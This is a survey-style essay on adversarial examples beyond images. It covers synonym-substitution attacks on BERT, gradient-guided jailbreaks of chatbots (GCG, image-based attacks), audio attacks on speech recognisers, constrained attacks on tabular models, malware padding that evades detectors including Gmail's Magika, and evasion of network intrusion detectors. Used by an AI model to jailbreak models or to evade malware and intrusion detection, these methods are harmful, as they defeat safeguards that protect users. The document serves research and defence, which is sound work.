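Suppose a model gave each word only two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and its nearest neighbour, "fine", at (0.6, 0.5). A gradient step of 0.05 in each number might move "good" to (0.95, 0.25). No word has those numbers, and rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again, so the text doesn't change. Reaching "fine" requires moving the first number eight times as far, and by then the gradient calculated at "good" may point the wrong way.

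The size of a change is also harder to measure in text. Changing one word in a review can preserve its meaning, as when "movie" replaces "film", or reverse it, as when "bad" replaces "good". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that a reader can always tell two different texts apart, so text has no real equivalent of the altered panda image.

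Researchers therefore usually replace the limit on distance with a minimum similarity. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define an adversarial text X′ by two conditions:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here X is the original text, F is the classifier, and Sim is a score for how similar the two texts are. ε is the lowest similarity allowed, instead of the largest change. The definition depends on how well the score captures similarity in meaning. Nobody has a formula for meaning, so Jin and colleagues used a separate neural network to estimate the similarity.

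### How TextFooler works

Jin and colleagues built TextFooler, an attack that replaces words in a text until a classifier changes its answer. It is a black-box attack, so it needs no gradients, but it does need the classifier's confidence in each label. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "when".
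3. Take the highest-ranked word and find up to 50 words with similar embeddings, using a set of embeddings designed to bring synonyms together.
4. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech or makes the sentence too dissimilar to the original.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise, choose the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and move on to the next word.

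In one example, a negative review described characters in "contrived situations" as "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler changed these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. A reader would still take the review as a complaint, although "engineered" is slightly less critical than "contrived".

The most advanced target was BERT, a language model from Google that developers often adapt to classify text. The table gives the results on samples of up to 1,000 texts per task.

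| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Full film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Reviews of businesses | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
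| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Ranking the words made the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words in the one-sentence reviews but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

TextFooler could easily make the fake-news detector label a real article as fake, but making it label a fake article as real was much harder. Someone spreading false news would want the wrong label on a fake article, so the detector is less vulnerable to them than the fake-news result suggests.

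### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Jin and colleagues asked native English speakers to label 100 altered texts from each of two tasks, film reviews and sentence pairs. Their labels matched those of the originals for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. They also judged most of the altered texts similar in meaning to the originals.

Morris and colleagues doubted that similarity ratings were a good test, because people may call two passages similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's average was 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". In one case it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the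 altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

The same researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits until people on average roughly agreed that the meaning survived, and made it reject ungrammatical changes. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. The minimum similarity between a word and its replacement mattered most. Morris and colleagues raised it to 0.9 from what they report as 0.5, though the original TextFooler paper gives 0.7. When they removed this limit and kept the others, the success rate on full film reviews rose back to 87%.

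Loose limits had also made TextFooler look better than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising texts. Under equal limits, the earlier attack succeeded slightly more often but needed over 40 times as many queries.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at why these replacements go wrong. One reason is that most words have several senses. "Urge" can replace "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not when a critic recommends a film. Of the 26,600 replacements they examined from PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, only about 20% fitted the sense of the original word. About 75% were synonyms of the word in a different sense.

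The embeddings that TextFooler uses did no better. Of 30 candidates for a word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and about 27 were neither synonyms nor antonyms nor other forms of the word. The problem is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since TextFooler's filters discard some bad candidates and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement.

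The lowest estimate of how many text attacks preserve meaning comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Crowdworkers saw individual replacements with a few words of context and rated whether the meaning was preserved. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it passed. If replacements pass or fail independently, an attack with two of them is valid about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), and one with three about 1% of the time. Allowing for how many words TextFooler usually changes, they estimated that about 4% of its successful attacks were valid.

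Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) reached a much milder conclusion about TextFooler in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They surveyed 378 people on short reviews altered by nine attacks. Participants gave 85.9% of TextFooler's examples the original label, close to the 88.8% for unaltered reviews. But they suspected a computer of altering 61.5% of TextFooler's examples, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered reviews.

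Some of the other attacks did worse, and people gave 28% of all the altered reviews a different label from the original. People also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

The 4% and the 85.9% are compatible because they measure different things. A film review can lose much of its exact meaning and still be clearly negative. The formal definition from image research only requires the correct label to stay the same, and most of TextFooler's film reviews meet that requirement. Fewer examples meet it when the label depends on exact wording. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that if the task is to judge whether "a kid is running" follows from another sentence, changing "kid" to "girl" can change the correct answer.

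*AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly in a task about pairs of questions, where one replacement changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". The paper presented a rival attack, so there was an incentive to find fault with TextFooler. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks using human judges and rated TextFooler the best overall.

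Whether a reader's suspicion matters depends on the attacker's aim. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing emails have to convince people, so awkward wording makes them useless even if they get past a filter. By contrast, Morris and colleagues describe someone sharing a pirated document with readers who know it has odd changes and don't care. TextFooler's success rates therefore overstate how easily an attacker could fool BERT with text that a reader would accept, by an amount that depends on the task and the reader.

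### Attacking chatbots through text and through images

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) come closest to directly comparing text and image attacks. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, they attacked related chatbots through both kinds of input, each time trying to make the chatbot produce abusive language.

One study tested two published text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, and allowed each to alter up to 30 tokens of the user's message. ARCA succeeded in 6% or 8% of cases against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid abusive replies, depending on where in the message the altered tokens were. GBDA succeeded in at most 1%. ARCA's success rates rose to 67% and 84% against GPT-2, an older model without such training.

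Carlini and colleagues used images to attack three chatbots, Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. These systems pass a picture through a vision model and convert the result into numbers that the language model can use like embeddings. Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA both use versions of Vicuna as their language model. Every stage from the pixels to the chatbot's reply is differentiable, so they could use PGD, the standard attack on image classifiers, and it succeeded in every case.

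The text test was harder, because the text attacks could change only 30 tokens while the image attack could change the image practically without limit. That freedom might have explained the difference in results, or Vicuna might really have been robust to text attacks. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tried the text attacks on problems they knew had solutions.

In these problems, an attack had to make GPT-2 produce an unlikely next word. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket if there is an opening bracket just before the name. The researchers found solutions by trying large numbers of short texts, then tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find any solution. ARCA solved only 11% of the problems and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 31% and 10%.

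The attacks were therefore missing solutions that existed, so their failure against Vicuna was not evidence that the model was safe. The problems used only GPT-2, because trying so many texts on a larger model would have taken too much computation. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed against chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. The image results supported this by showing that some numerical inputs could make the language model misbehave, though they couldn't prove that any sequence of real words would do the same.

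### How gradients came to guide a search over tokens

Results published within weeks supported the conjecture. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., July 2023) introduced the jailbreak method GCG and reported that it made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. This showed that Vicuna was not robust to text attacks, although the figure isn't directly comparable with ARCA's 6% to 8%, because Carlini and colleagues required particular abusive words.

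*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the method as a combination of greedy search and gradients. A greedy search repeatedly makes whichever single change looks best at the moment. The gradient estimates which token replacements are likely to help, but only roughly, because replacing a token is a large change. The attack therefore uses the gradient to choose which replacements to try, then runs the model to find out which ones work.

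Researchers had used gradients to choose changes to text since at least 2017, so GCG improved the search rather than introducing a new principle. Text remained harder to attack than images. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as extremely inefficient and close to random. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) report in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* that a single optimised image overrode chatbots' safeguards more often than text-only attacks did, though they were comparing their own method with others.

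People are better at attacking language models than automated methods are, according to Rando and colleagues. Many successful jailbreaks use role play, persuasion or a long conversation, which are hard to express as an optimisation problem. Automated searches tend to produce gibberish instead. With image classifiers, automated attacks consistently outperformed people.

### Are attacks on language models harder to study?

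*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than small changes to images. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

A changed image label is easy to check, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the reply is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies checked for success by looking for particular words in the reply. Carlini and colleagues used this method in their 2023 comparison and found that it sometimes miscounted. One reply from Vicuna swore at the user, then called this a joke and offered to help, but was counted as a successful attack.

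The lack of a precise goal also makes the strongest attack harder to find. Researchers can't calculate a gradient for harm, so they use substitutes, such as the probability that the chatbot's reply begins by agreeing to the request. Defence is harder too, because developers of language models can train only against jailbreaks they already know, whereas adversarial training on images relies on an attack that reliably finds some of the most damaging changes.

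Many studies now use a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if its information is useless. A defence can score almost perfectly just by using a filter similar to the judge. A chatbot that refuses everything would be completely safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness too, and no single test does that. Companies also change their chatbots without announcing it, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

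Rando and colleagues set out several opposing views. One is that the difficulty is a sign of maturity, because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks are simpler to prevent than image attacks, because an image classifier has to recognise guacamole in a picture of guacamole but not in a picture of a cat, whereas a chatbot should not give instructions for making explosives in any context. They reply that the same instructions can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

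Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but they attribute this to better average behaviour. Most models still produce harmful replies under a determined attack, and one success may be enough to cause harm if the information is dangerous.

Their criticism of how researchers evaluate attacks is convincing, but their historical contrast is too sharp. Morris and colleagues found in 2020 that researchers attacking ordinary text classifiers had no shared definition of success, even though those classifiers had a fixed list of labels. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from language itself and existed before chatbots. The image problem was well defined only because researchers agreed to use mathematical norms in place of human judgement.

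Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 problems with known solutions, which shows that attacks on text can also have an exact measure of success. Rando and colleagues recommend working on more problems of this kind when the aim is scientific understanding. Their claim of "not making any progress" is stronger than their evidence supports, because they argue from case studies and don't measure progress. Researchers did at least get better at attacking text between ARCA and GCG.

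### Speech as a middle case

A digital recording is nearly continuous, like a photograph, and rounding matters even less because a common audio format has 65,536 levels instead of 256. Neural speech recognisers are also usually differentiable from the transcript back to the recording, so an attacker can use gradients directly.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. They had white-box access to the model and looked for the quietest change to a recording that would make it produce a transcript of their choice.

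A transcript is a more complicated target than an image label. DeepSpeech divides a recording into short slices and estimates the probability of each letter in each slice. The same sentence can fit the slices in many ways, depending on how long each sound lasts. DeepSpeech's loss function adds up the probabilities of all of these, so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance where each letter should go.

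Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every recording they tested. It could make the model transcribe any phrase, up to about 50 characters per second of audio. On average, the peak of the added sound was 31 decibels below the peak of the original recording, or about 3% as high. They compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. A one-step attack like FGSM wasn't enough to produce a chosen sentence, so they needed many small steps.

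Decibels match human hearing only loosely, just as norms only loosely match human vision. A faint hiss is noticeable in a pause but may be inaudible under a loud sound of similar pitch, an effect called auditory masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin and colleagues (2019) used a model of this effect to hide their changes beneath the louder parts of the speech. They could still make the recogniser produce any full sentence they chose, and a listening test supported their claim that the changes were practically inaudible.

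Both of these results depend on feeding the altered file straight into the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when played aloud, because the loudspeaker, the echoes in the room and the microphone all change the sound. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) included simulated playback and echoes in the search, much as attackers who print stickers simulate different camera angles. Its examples worked through the air against DeepSpeech, but only for short phrases. Qin and colleagues tried full sentences, but in simulated rooms rather than real ones.

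Newer speech recognisers have some of the same weaknesses as language models. OpenAI's Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces an end-of-text marker. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina and colleagues used gradients to create a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper produce this marker immediately. Adding the sound to the start of recordings made Whisper return an empty transcript for over 97% of them. The sound also worked on speech that was not used to create it, so an attacker could prepare it in advance instead of calculating a new change for each recording. Listeners can hear the sound, but it doesn't alter the speech that follows.

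## How do attacks on tabular data, malware and network-traffic models differ?

Attacks on tables, programs and network traffic are harder to build than attacks on images, because many possible changes produce something that can't exist or no longer works. Almost any grid of pixel values is a valid image, but changing one field of a loan application can make it contradict another, and an altered program may not start. However, the attacker can often make much larger changes, since nobody checks whether a program's raw bytes look normal.

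### Three kinds of constraint on a table

Take an invented application to a lender:

| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Age | 34 |
| Dependants | 1 |
| Annual income | €30,000 |
| Loan requested | €9,000 |
| Card debt | €2,000 |
| Car-loan debt | €4,000 |
| Total debt | €6,000 |
| Payments missed in the past year | 0 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe three kinds of constraint on changes to a record like this. One kind, mutability constraints, covers columns the attacker can't alter. An applicant can't change their age, but can choose how much to borrow. These constraints depend on who is attacking. The applicant can't edit a credit agency's record of missed payments, but a corrupt employee of the agency perhaps could.

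Structural constraints keep each value in the right range and of the right type. An applicant can't have 1.02 dependants or be 200 years old. Categories such as employment status need particular care because models usually take them in one-hot form, with a column for each option, set to 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. An attack that treats these columns like pixels may set "employed" to 0.9 and "unemployed" to 0.1, which doesn't correspond to any valid category.

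Inter-feature dependencies link columns to one another. In this example, total debt must equal card debt plus car-loan debt. Suppose the lender also refuses to consider loans above 40% of income, which makes the limit €12,000.

Now suppose that the applicant can afford the loan, the model rightly approves it, and each of the following changes makes the model refuse.

| Change | Is the record valid? | Correct decision | Adversarial example? |
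|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt goes from €6,000 to €6,010 | No, the two debts still add up to €6,000 | None, as no such applicant can exist | No |
| Missed payments go from 0 to 3 | Yes | Refuse | No |
| Loan requested goes from €9,000 to €9,050 | Yes | Approve | Yes |

Each of the three changes alters one column, so they are all the same size under the L0 norm. The change to total debt is the smallest in euros, but checking the sum would reveal it. Only the extra €50 on the loan describes an applicant who could exist and could still afford to repay, so only that refusal is a mistake.

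A dishonest applicant would normally want the opposite error, an approval that should have been a refusal. By the same reasoning, approving someone after they pay off a debt isn't an error, because their risk really is lower.

Kireev and colleagues, whose work the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers, argue that requiring the correct decision to stay the same suits tabular data badly. In their view, an attack is a real threat if the attacker gets what they want with a record that could exist, even if the correct label has changed. This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker can achieve but a poor way to count a model's mistakes, because a model that turns down an applicant with three missed payments hasn't made a mistake.

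### What the 2025 review counted

A systematic review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, published in June 2025, included 53 papers from 46 venues, containing 61 attacks. Of these, 32 are black-box, 6 are grey-box and 23 (38%) are white-box. In the FRAME dataset, about 55% of the attacks on vision models are white-box. The review suggests that researchers expect attackers to have limited access to models for tabular data.

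Image research has still strongly influenced the methods. Of 19 attacks that use gradients, 13 adapt a standard image attack, usually by adding either a step that makes the record valid again or a penalty for breaking the rules. Another 23 attacks use no gradients, 15 train a model to produce the changes, and 6 combine methods. The counts for these four groups add up to 63 instead of 61, so at least one must be slightly wrong.

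The count certainly understates the total number of attacks on models that read lists of numbers. The database search required the exact phrase "tabular data", which many security researchers have no reason to use when they write about spam or network traffic. The reviewers partly made up for this by following citations, and 19 of their 53 papers concern cybersecurity. But they also excluded attacks that change the original object before software turns it into a table, which rules out much of the work on malware.

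The review's 53 papers clearly don't represent all the research outside images, text and speech. Its earliest attack comes from 2018, although researchers had been attacking spam filters since 2004. Adversa's 18% share for analytics would also amount to about 350 papers by 2019, if it is a share of the whole collection. That figure includes defences and attacks on graphs, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

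### How attacks keep a record valid

Simple constraints on single columns are easy to enforce. An attack can ignore the gradient for any column it mustn't change, round a count such as the number of dependants to a whole number, and clip a value that leaves its permitted range. Dependencies between columns are harder to enforce, because correcting one column can make another invalid.

Suppose a step of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard image attack, changes the application's card debt to €2,160, its car-loan debt to €3,900 and its total debt to €6,120. The two debts add up to only €6,060. There are two straightforward ways to correct this:

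- Repair recalculates one column from the others. It keeps both debts and sets the total to €6,060.
- Projection finds the nearest valid record. With distance measured in euros, it adds €20 to each debt and takes €20 off the total, which gives €2,180 + €3,920 = €6,100.

Projection changes the attacker's numbers less overall, but it requires calculating the nearest valid record, which may be difficult if the rules are complicated. Both corrections can also weaken the attack. If the high total debt would have led to a refusal, a correction that reduces it may reverse the decision.

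CAPGD, one of the attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues review, repairs columns linked by an equation, such as the total debt, and subtracts a penalty from the attacker's score when the record breaks other rules. For the lender's limit, the penalty could be the number of euros by which the loan exceeds 40% of income. Another attack, CaFA, extracts rules from the data and makes the altered record follow them again using a logic solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions.

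MoEvA searches without using gradients. It starts with many altered copies of a record, keeps the most promising, then combines and alters them again. To choose which copies to keep, it weighs how close each one comes to fooling the model, how much it differs from the original and whether it obeys the rules. This takes longer than following a gradient but succeeds more often. A combined attack called CAA therefore tries CAPGD first and uses MoEvA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

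Some attacks instead train a generative model on real records, which is meant to produce valid records without explicit constraints. This works poorly on complicated tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of the generated records violated at least some of the constraints. Dyrmishi's earlier work added a step to repair such violations.

Even a good method needs the right rules, because a missing rule lets impossible records through and an unnecessary one makes the method miss attacks that would work. Most studies that directly enforce dependencies use handwritten rules. Of the 53 papers, 44 consider in some way whether the altered records are possible, but only 13 enforce all three kinds of constraint. Many published success rates may therefore include records that a basic data check would reject.

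### Why decision trees have no useful gradient

Many models for tabular data consist of decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the loan is above €9,025, and gives each combination of results a fixed score. Methods such as random forests and gradient boosting combine the scores of many trees.

Suppose a tree gives the applicant above a score of 0.70 for any loan up to €9,025 and 0.45 for any larger loan, and the lender approves scores above 0.50. At €9,000, raising the loan by one euro leaves the score at 0.70, so the gradient is zero. The fast gradient sign method and PGD move each value according to the sign of its gradient, so they wouldn't change the loan here, although an extra €50 would turn approval into refusal. Adding up hundreds of trees makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the score is still flat between them.

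An attacker can still target a tree whose gradient is zero, but needs a method that doesn't use that gradient, such as trying many variants of a record and watching the score. The attacker can also build adversarial examples against a neural network trained on similar data and hope they transfer to the trees.

### Benchmarks for attacks on tables

Benchmarks for tabular attacks differ in whether they require valid records. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, TabularBench discards adversarial examples that break the constraints on valid records. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses five attacks from image research and measures how far the altered records stray from normal data.

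The tests covered eleven datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, which is linear, and three kinds of neural network. None of the models was tree-based, so the results don't cover one of the most common choices for tabular data. Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, limit how much any one column can change. The other two, C&W and DeepFool, look for a small total change across all columns.

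The first group generally fooled the models more often, but most of the records it produced were outliers. That means they lay further from the bulk of the data than chance would explain, after allowing for how the columns normally vary together. The table shows the share of altered records that were outliers on the three datasets that contain both categories and numbers.

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | C&W | DeepFool |
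|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | About 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
| COMPAS (criminal justice records) | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| Electricity (market data) | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |

C&W's low outlier rates are unimpressive on Adult and COMPAS, where it often failed to fool the model and changed the records so little that they still looked normal. But on Electricity, it succeeded nearly every time against three of the four models and still produced few outliers.

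An outlier isn't necessarily impossible, since some real people have unusual records. The results for categories are better evidence of invalid records. Against neural networks, four of the five attacks changed at most about 1% of the category columns, while PGD changed about half. The Adult dataset has eight categories, which one-hot encoding spreads over 99 columns. Changing a person's answer in all eight would alter only 16 columns, because each change switches one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If the benchmark counted encoded columns, PGD must have altered about 50, so many of its records can't describe a real person because they give several answers, or none, for the same category. He et al. instead interpret the result as a sign that PGD copes well with categories.

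The comparison between attacks is also uneven. He and colleagues report a standard budget of 0.3 for the first three attacks, on columns scaled from 0 to 1. In a dataset with five columns, the largest possible L2 distance at that budget is 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, but they report an average of 1.05 for FGSM against one model. Some tests must have used a larger budget, so small differences between the attacks' scores mean little.

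### From numbers back to a working program

Programs and network traffic add a further difficulty. Let z be a real object, such as a program, and let φ(z) be the list of numbers that software computes from it for the model f. An attack in feature space looks for a list x′ that the model gets wrong. An attack in problem space has to find a real object z′ such that

f(φ(z′)) is wrong and z′ still does its job

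There may be no z′ whose numbers equal x′. Even if one exists, the attacker may be unable to find it, because φ usually discards information and can't be reversed. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes this as a major barrier to using gradients against security software.

Suppose a network connection has four packets, of 100, 200, 300 and 400 bytes. The detector's inputs are the longest packet (400), the average length (250) and the total (1,000). Following the gradient might mean raising the longest packet to 500 and leaving the other two inputs unchanged. But if the attacker adds 100 bytes to the longest packet, the average rises to 275 and the total to 1,100. These unwanted changes are called side-effect features, and they may help or harm the attack. Keeping the average at 250 would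 require removing 100 bytes from the other packets, and the intrusion may need those bytes.

Attackers usually modify malware by adding or overwriting only material that the program doesn't use. Demetrio and colleagues list several suitable places in a Windows program. Every Windows program file begins with a section for the obsolete DOS system, and an attacker can overwrite most of that section. There are often unused gaps between later sections, and the attacker can also append bytes to the end of the file or insert a new section.

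They used these places to attack two kinds of detector. Against neural networks that read a program's bytes directly, the attack could use gradients to choose up to 4 kilobytes of added content, and detection rates fell within 5 to 20 rounds. The other detector used decision trees, so the attack tried adding pieces of harmless programs in new sections and kept the combinations that looked least suspicious. This second attack needed 10 to 500 queries, which Demetrio and colleagues compare with tens of thousands for earlier black-box attacks.

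The successful changes to programs were large. The attack on the tree-based detector added 700 kilobytes on average, far too much to count as an "imperceptible" change to an image file. A computer running the malware ignores the extra content.

Demetrio and colleagues also altered a sample of Petya, a well-known piece of ransomware, to fool the tree-based detector, and submitted it to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many commercial scanners. The number of scanners that recognised Petya fell from 59 to 40, even though the attack was designed for a different detector. This was only one sample, and most of the scanners still caught it.

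### A test on Gmail's malware detection

The best evidence from a working product comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, then all at Google or Google DeepMind, attacked one part of Gmail's defences against malicious attachments.

Gmail first checks an attachment quickly for known malware. It then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow. One tool it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of the file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Magika doesn't detect malware, but if it misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type, Gmail may send the PDF to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs.

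Google had released Magika publicly and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could make a white-box attack, which is unusual for a commercial security system. Nasr and colleagues adapted GCG, a gradient-guided search used to jailbreak chatbots, to choose bytes instead of words. Changing 5 bytes made Magika misclassify about 90% of files in tests that didn't check whether the files still worked.

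The second test required files to still work after the attack. A PDF has to begin with particular bytes or the computer won't recognise it, and many formats record the lengths of their parts, so the attack could change only bytes that the format leaves free. These include comments in a PDF, file names in a ZIP archive and text notes in a PNG image. The attack then needed 13 bytes to fool Magika on 90% of files, across seven common formats. The two tests used different mixes of files, so the extra 8 bytes are only a rough measure of how much harder the attack is when files must still work.

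The 90% figure measures Magika's mistakes on samples of different file types, not the share of malicious files that would get through Gmail. For the full system, Nasr and colleagues describe a single malicious PDF that reached a second account they controlled. They chose one that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, and altered it to deceive an older file-type checker as well as Magika. They also removed the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The file still opened correctly on one version of Linux, but on some other systems the victim might have to restore the ending first.

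The researchers then looked for a defence that would work if Google kept the new parameters secret. Retraining Magika from a different random start reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 35% with 10 bytes changed. An attacker could regain much of that loss by training several substitute models and looking for changes that fooled them all. Against the team's final defence, which Gmail has since adopted, even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

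Nasr and colleagues count the bytes an attack changes because a larger number suggests that the attack was harder to carry out. They don't use the count to measure how noticeable the attack is. A malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as malicious as before, and altering a comment doesn't affect what the reader sees.

### Are attacks on network intrusion detectors practical?

A network intrusion detection system monitors an organisation's network traffic and alerts administrators to signs of a break-in. Researchers have published many attacks on machine-learning versions of these systems, but elShehaby and Matrawy argue that the attacks would rarely work outside the laboratory.

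A network intruder doesn't normally see the detector's output, so they can't try a change and check whether it worked. They also don't know which numbers the detector computes from the traffic, and they can't edit those numbers directly, although most published attacks assume that they can. Some of the numbers describe the target computer's replies, which the intruder doesn't control. Malware authors have more access, because they can test a file on any scanner they can obtain before sending it to a victim.

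An attacker must also keep the traffic both valid and harmful. Receiving computers discard packets with incorrect headers, and changing a packet's contents may remove the command the attacker wanted to send. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, researchers who alter real traffic seldom test whether the result is still harmful.

They searched the literature from 2022 onwards for exceptions and describe three attacks that come close to being practical:

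| Attack | How it works | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues (2024) | Adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets, without any knowledge of the detector | Some changes don't help, and some make the traffic easier to detect |
| Ennaji and colleagues (2025) | Infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and lost packets | The signs are unreliable, and collecting them takes time during which the intruder may be caught |
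| Debicha and colleagues (2023) | Builds altered traffic against a substitute model, changing only its duration, number of packets and number of bytes | It assumes that the intruder has half of the detector's training data |

The objection to Debicha and colleagues is serious because an outsider is unlikely to collect that much labelled traffic. The objection to random padding is weaker, because an attack that takes almost no effort can be worth trying even if it often fails, at least for an intruder who can tolerate being noticed. elShehaby and Matrawy use the word "impractical" in their title, but they concede that all three attacks could be "potentially lethal".

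They also argue that regular retraining makes attacks outdated. To test this, they trained three kinds of detector on recorded traffic and used gradients to attack them in feature space, which sharply reduced accuracy. They then retrained the detectors on newer traffic and repeated the attack with gradients from the previous day's model. Accuracy recovered to above 90% and stayed there after another day.

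This result probably overstates how much retraining protects a detector. The attack used gradients from a single old model, and an attacker who expected retraining would look for changes that fool several models at once. Nasr and colleagues got past retrained versions of Magika this way. The tactic might work less well on network traffic, but elShehaby and Matrawy didn't test it. They compare attacking a constantly retrained detector to adding random noise, but their three days of data can't establish that.

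The same researchers tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on recorded traffic in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, May 2026), and found that smaller networks were usually harder to fool. The network they recommend has a single hidden layer, uses 30 of the 123 columns as input, and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative values inside the network into zero. At the largest budget, attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time, compared with more than half the time against larger, adversarially trained networks.

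Attacks were generally more successful when the data had more columns, which agrees with the theory that a large number of inputs helps an attacker. But at some budgets, networks with 12 columns were easier to fool than those with 30.

There is good reason to doubt that the recommended network is as robust as it seems. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which the gradient disappears and leaves the attack with no direction to follow. As with decision trees, this may stop the attack without removing the model's mistakes. All three attacks in the study follow gradients, so an attack that simply tried many variants might have done much better. The study also didn't compare the small network with an adversarially trained network of the same size, so it can't show that a simple design can replace adversarial training.

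The May paper repeats the view that gradient attacks are "not particularly practical" against real intrusion detectors. Both it and the earlier paper are drafts by the same two researchers, and it cites the earlier one for much of the argument, so it isn't independent support. Their case against gradient attacks is still persuasive where the intruder can't see the detector's numerical inputs or its output. It doesn't show that the detectors are hard to evade, because the attack the researchers consider most practical, adding random bytes to packets, doesn't need a gradient.

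## Do real attackers target the models that researchers study?

Real attackers target some of the models that researchers study, including image classifiers, but they seem to use much simpler methods than researchers do. Phishers blur the logos on their pages, and fraudsters have shown fake faces to a tax office's face-recognition system. Researchers who looked for crimes committed with gradient-based attacks found none, although such attacks would be hard to recognise.

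### What security researchers publish

The best-known comparison of research with practice is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

In 63% of these 88 papers, the experiments used images. Only 5%, about four papers, dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Those shares are surprising for security conferences, and further evidence that vision's lead doesn't come only from vision conferences.

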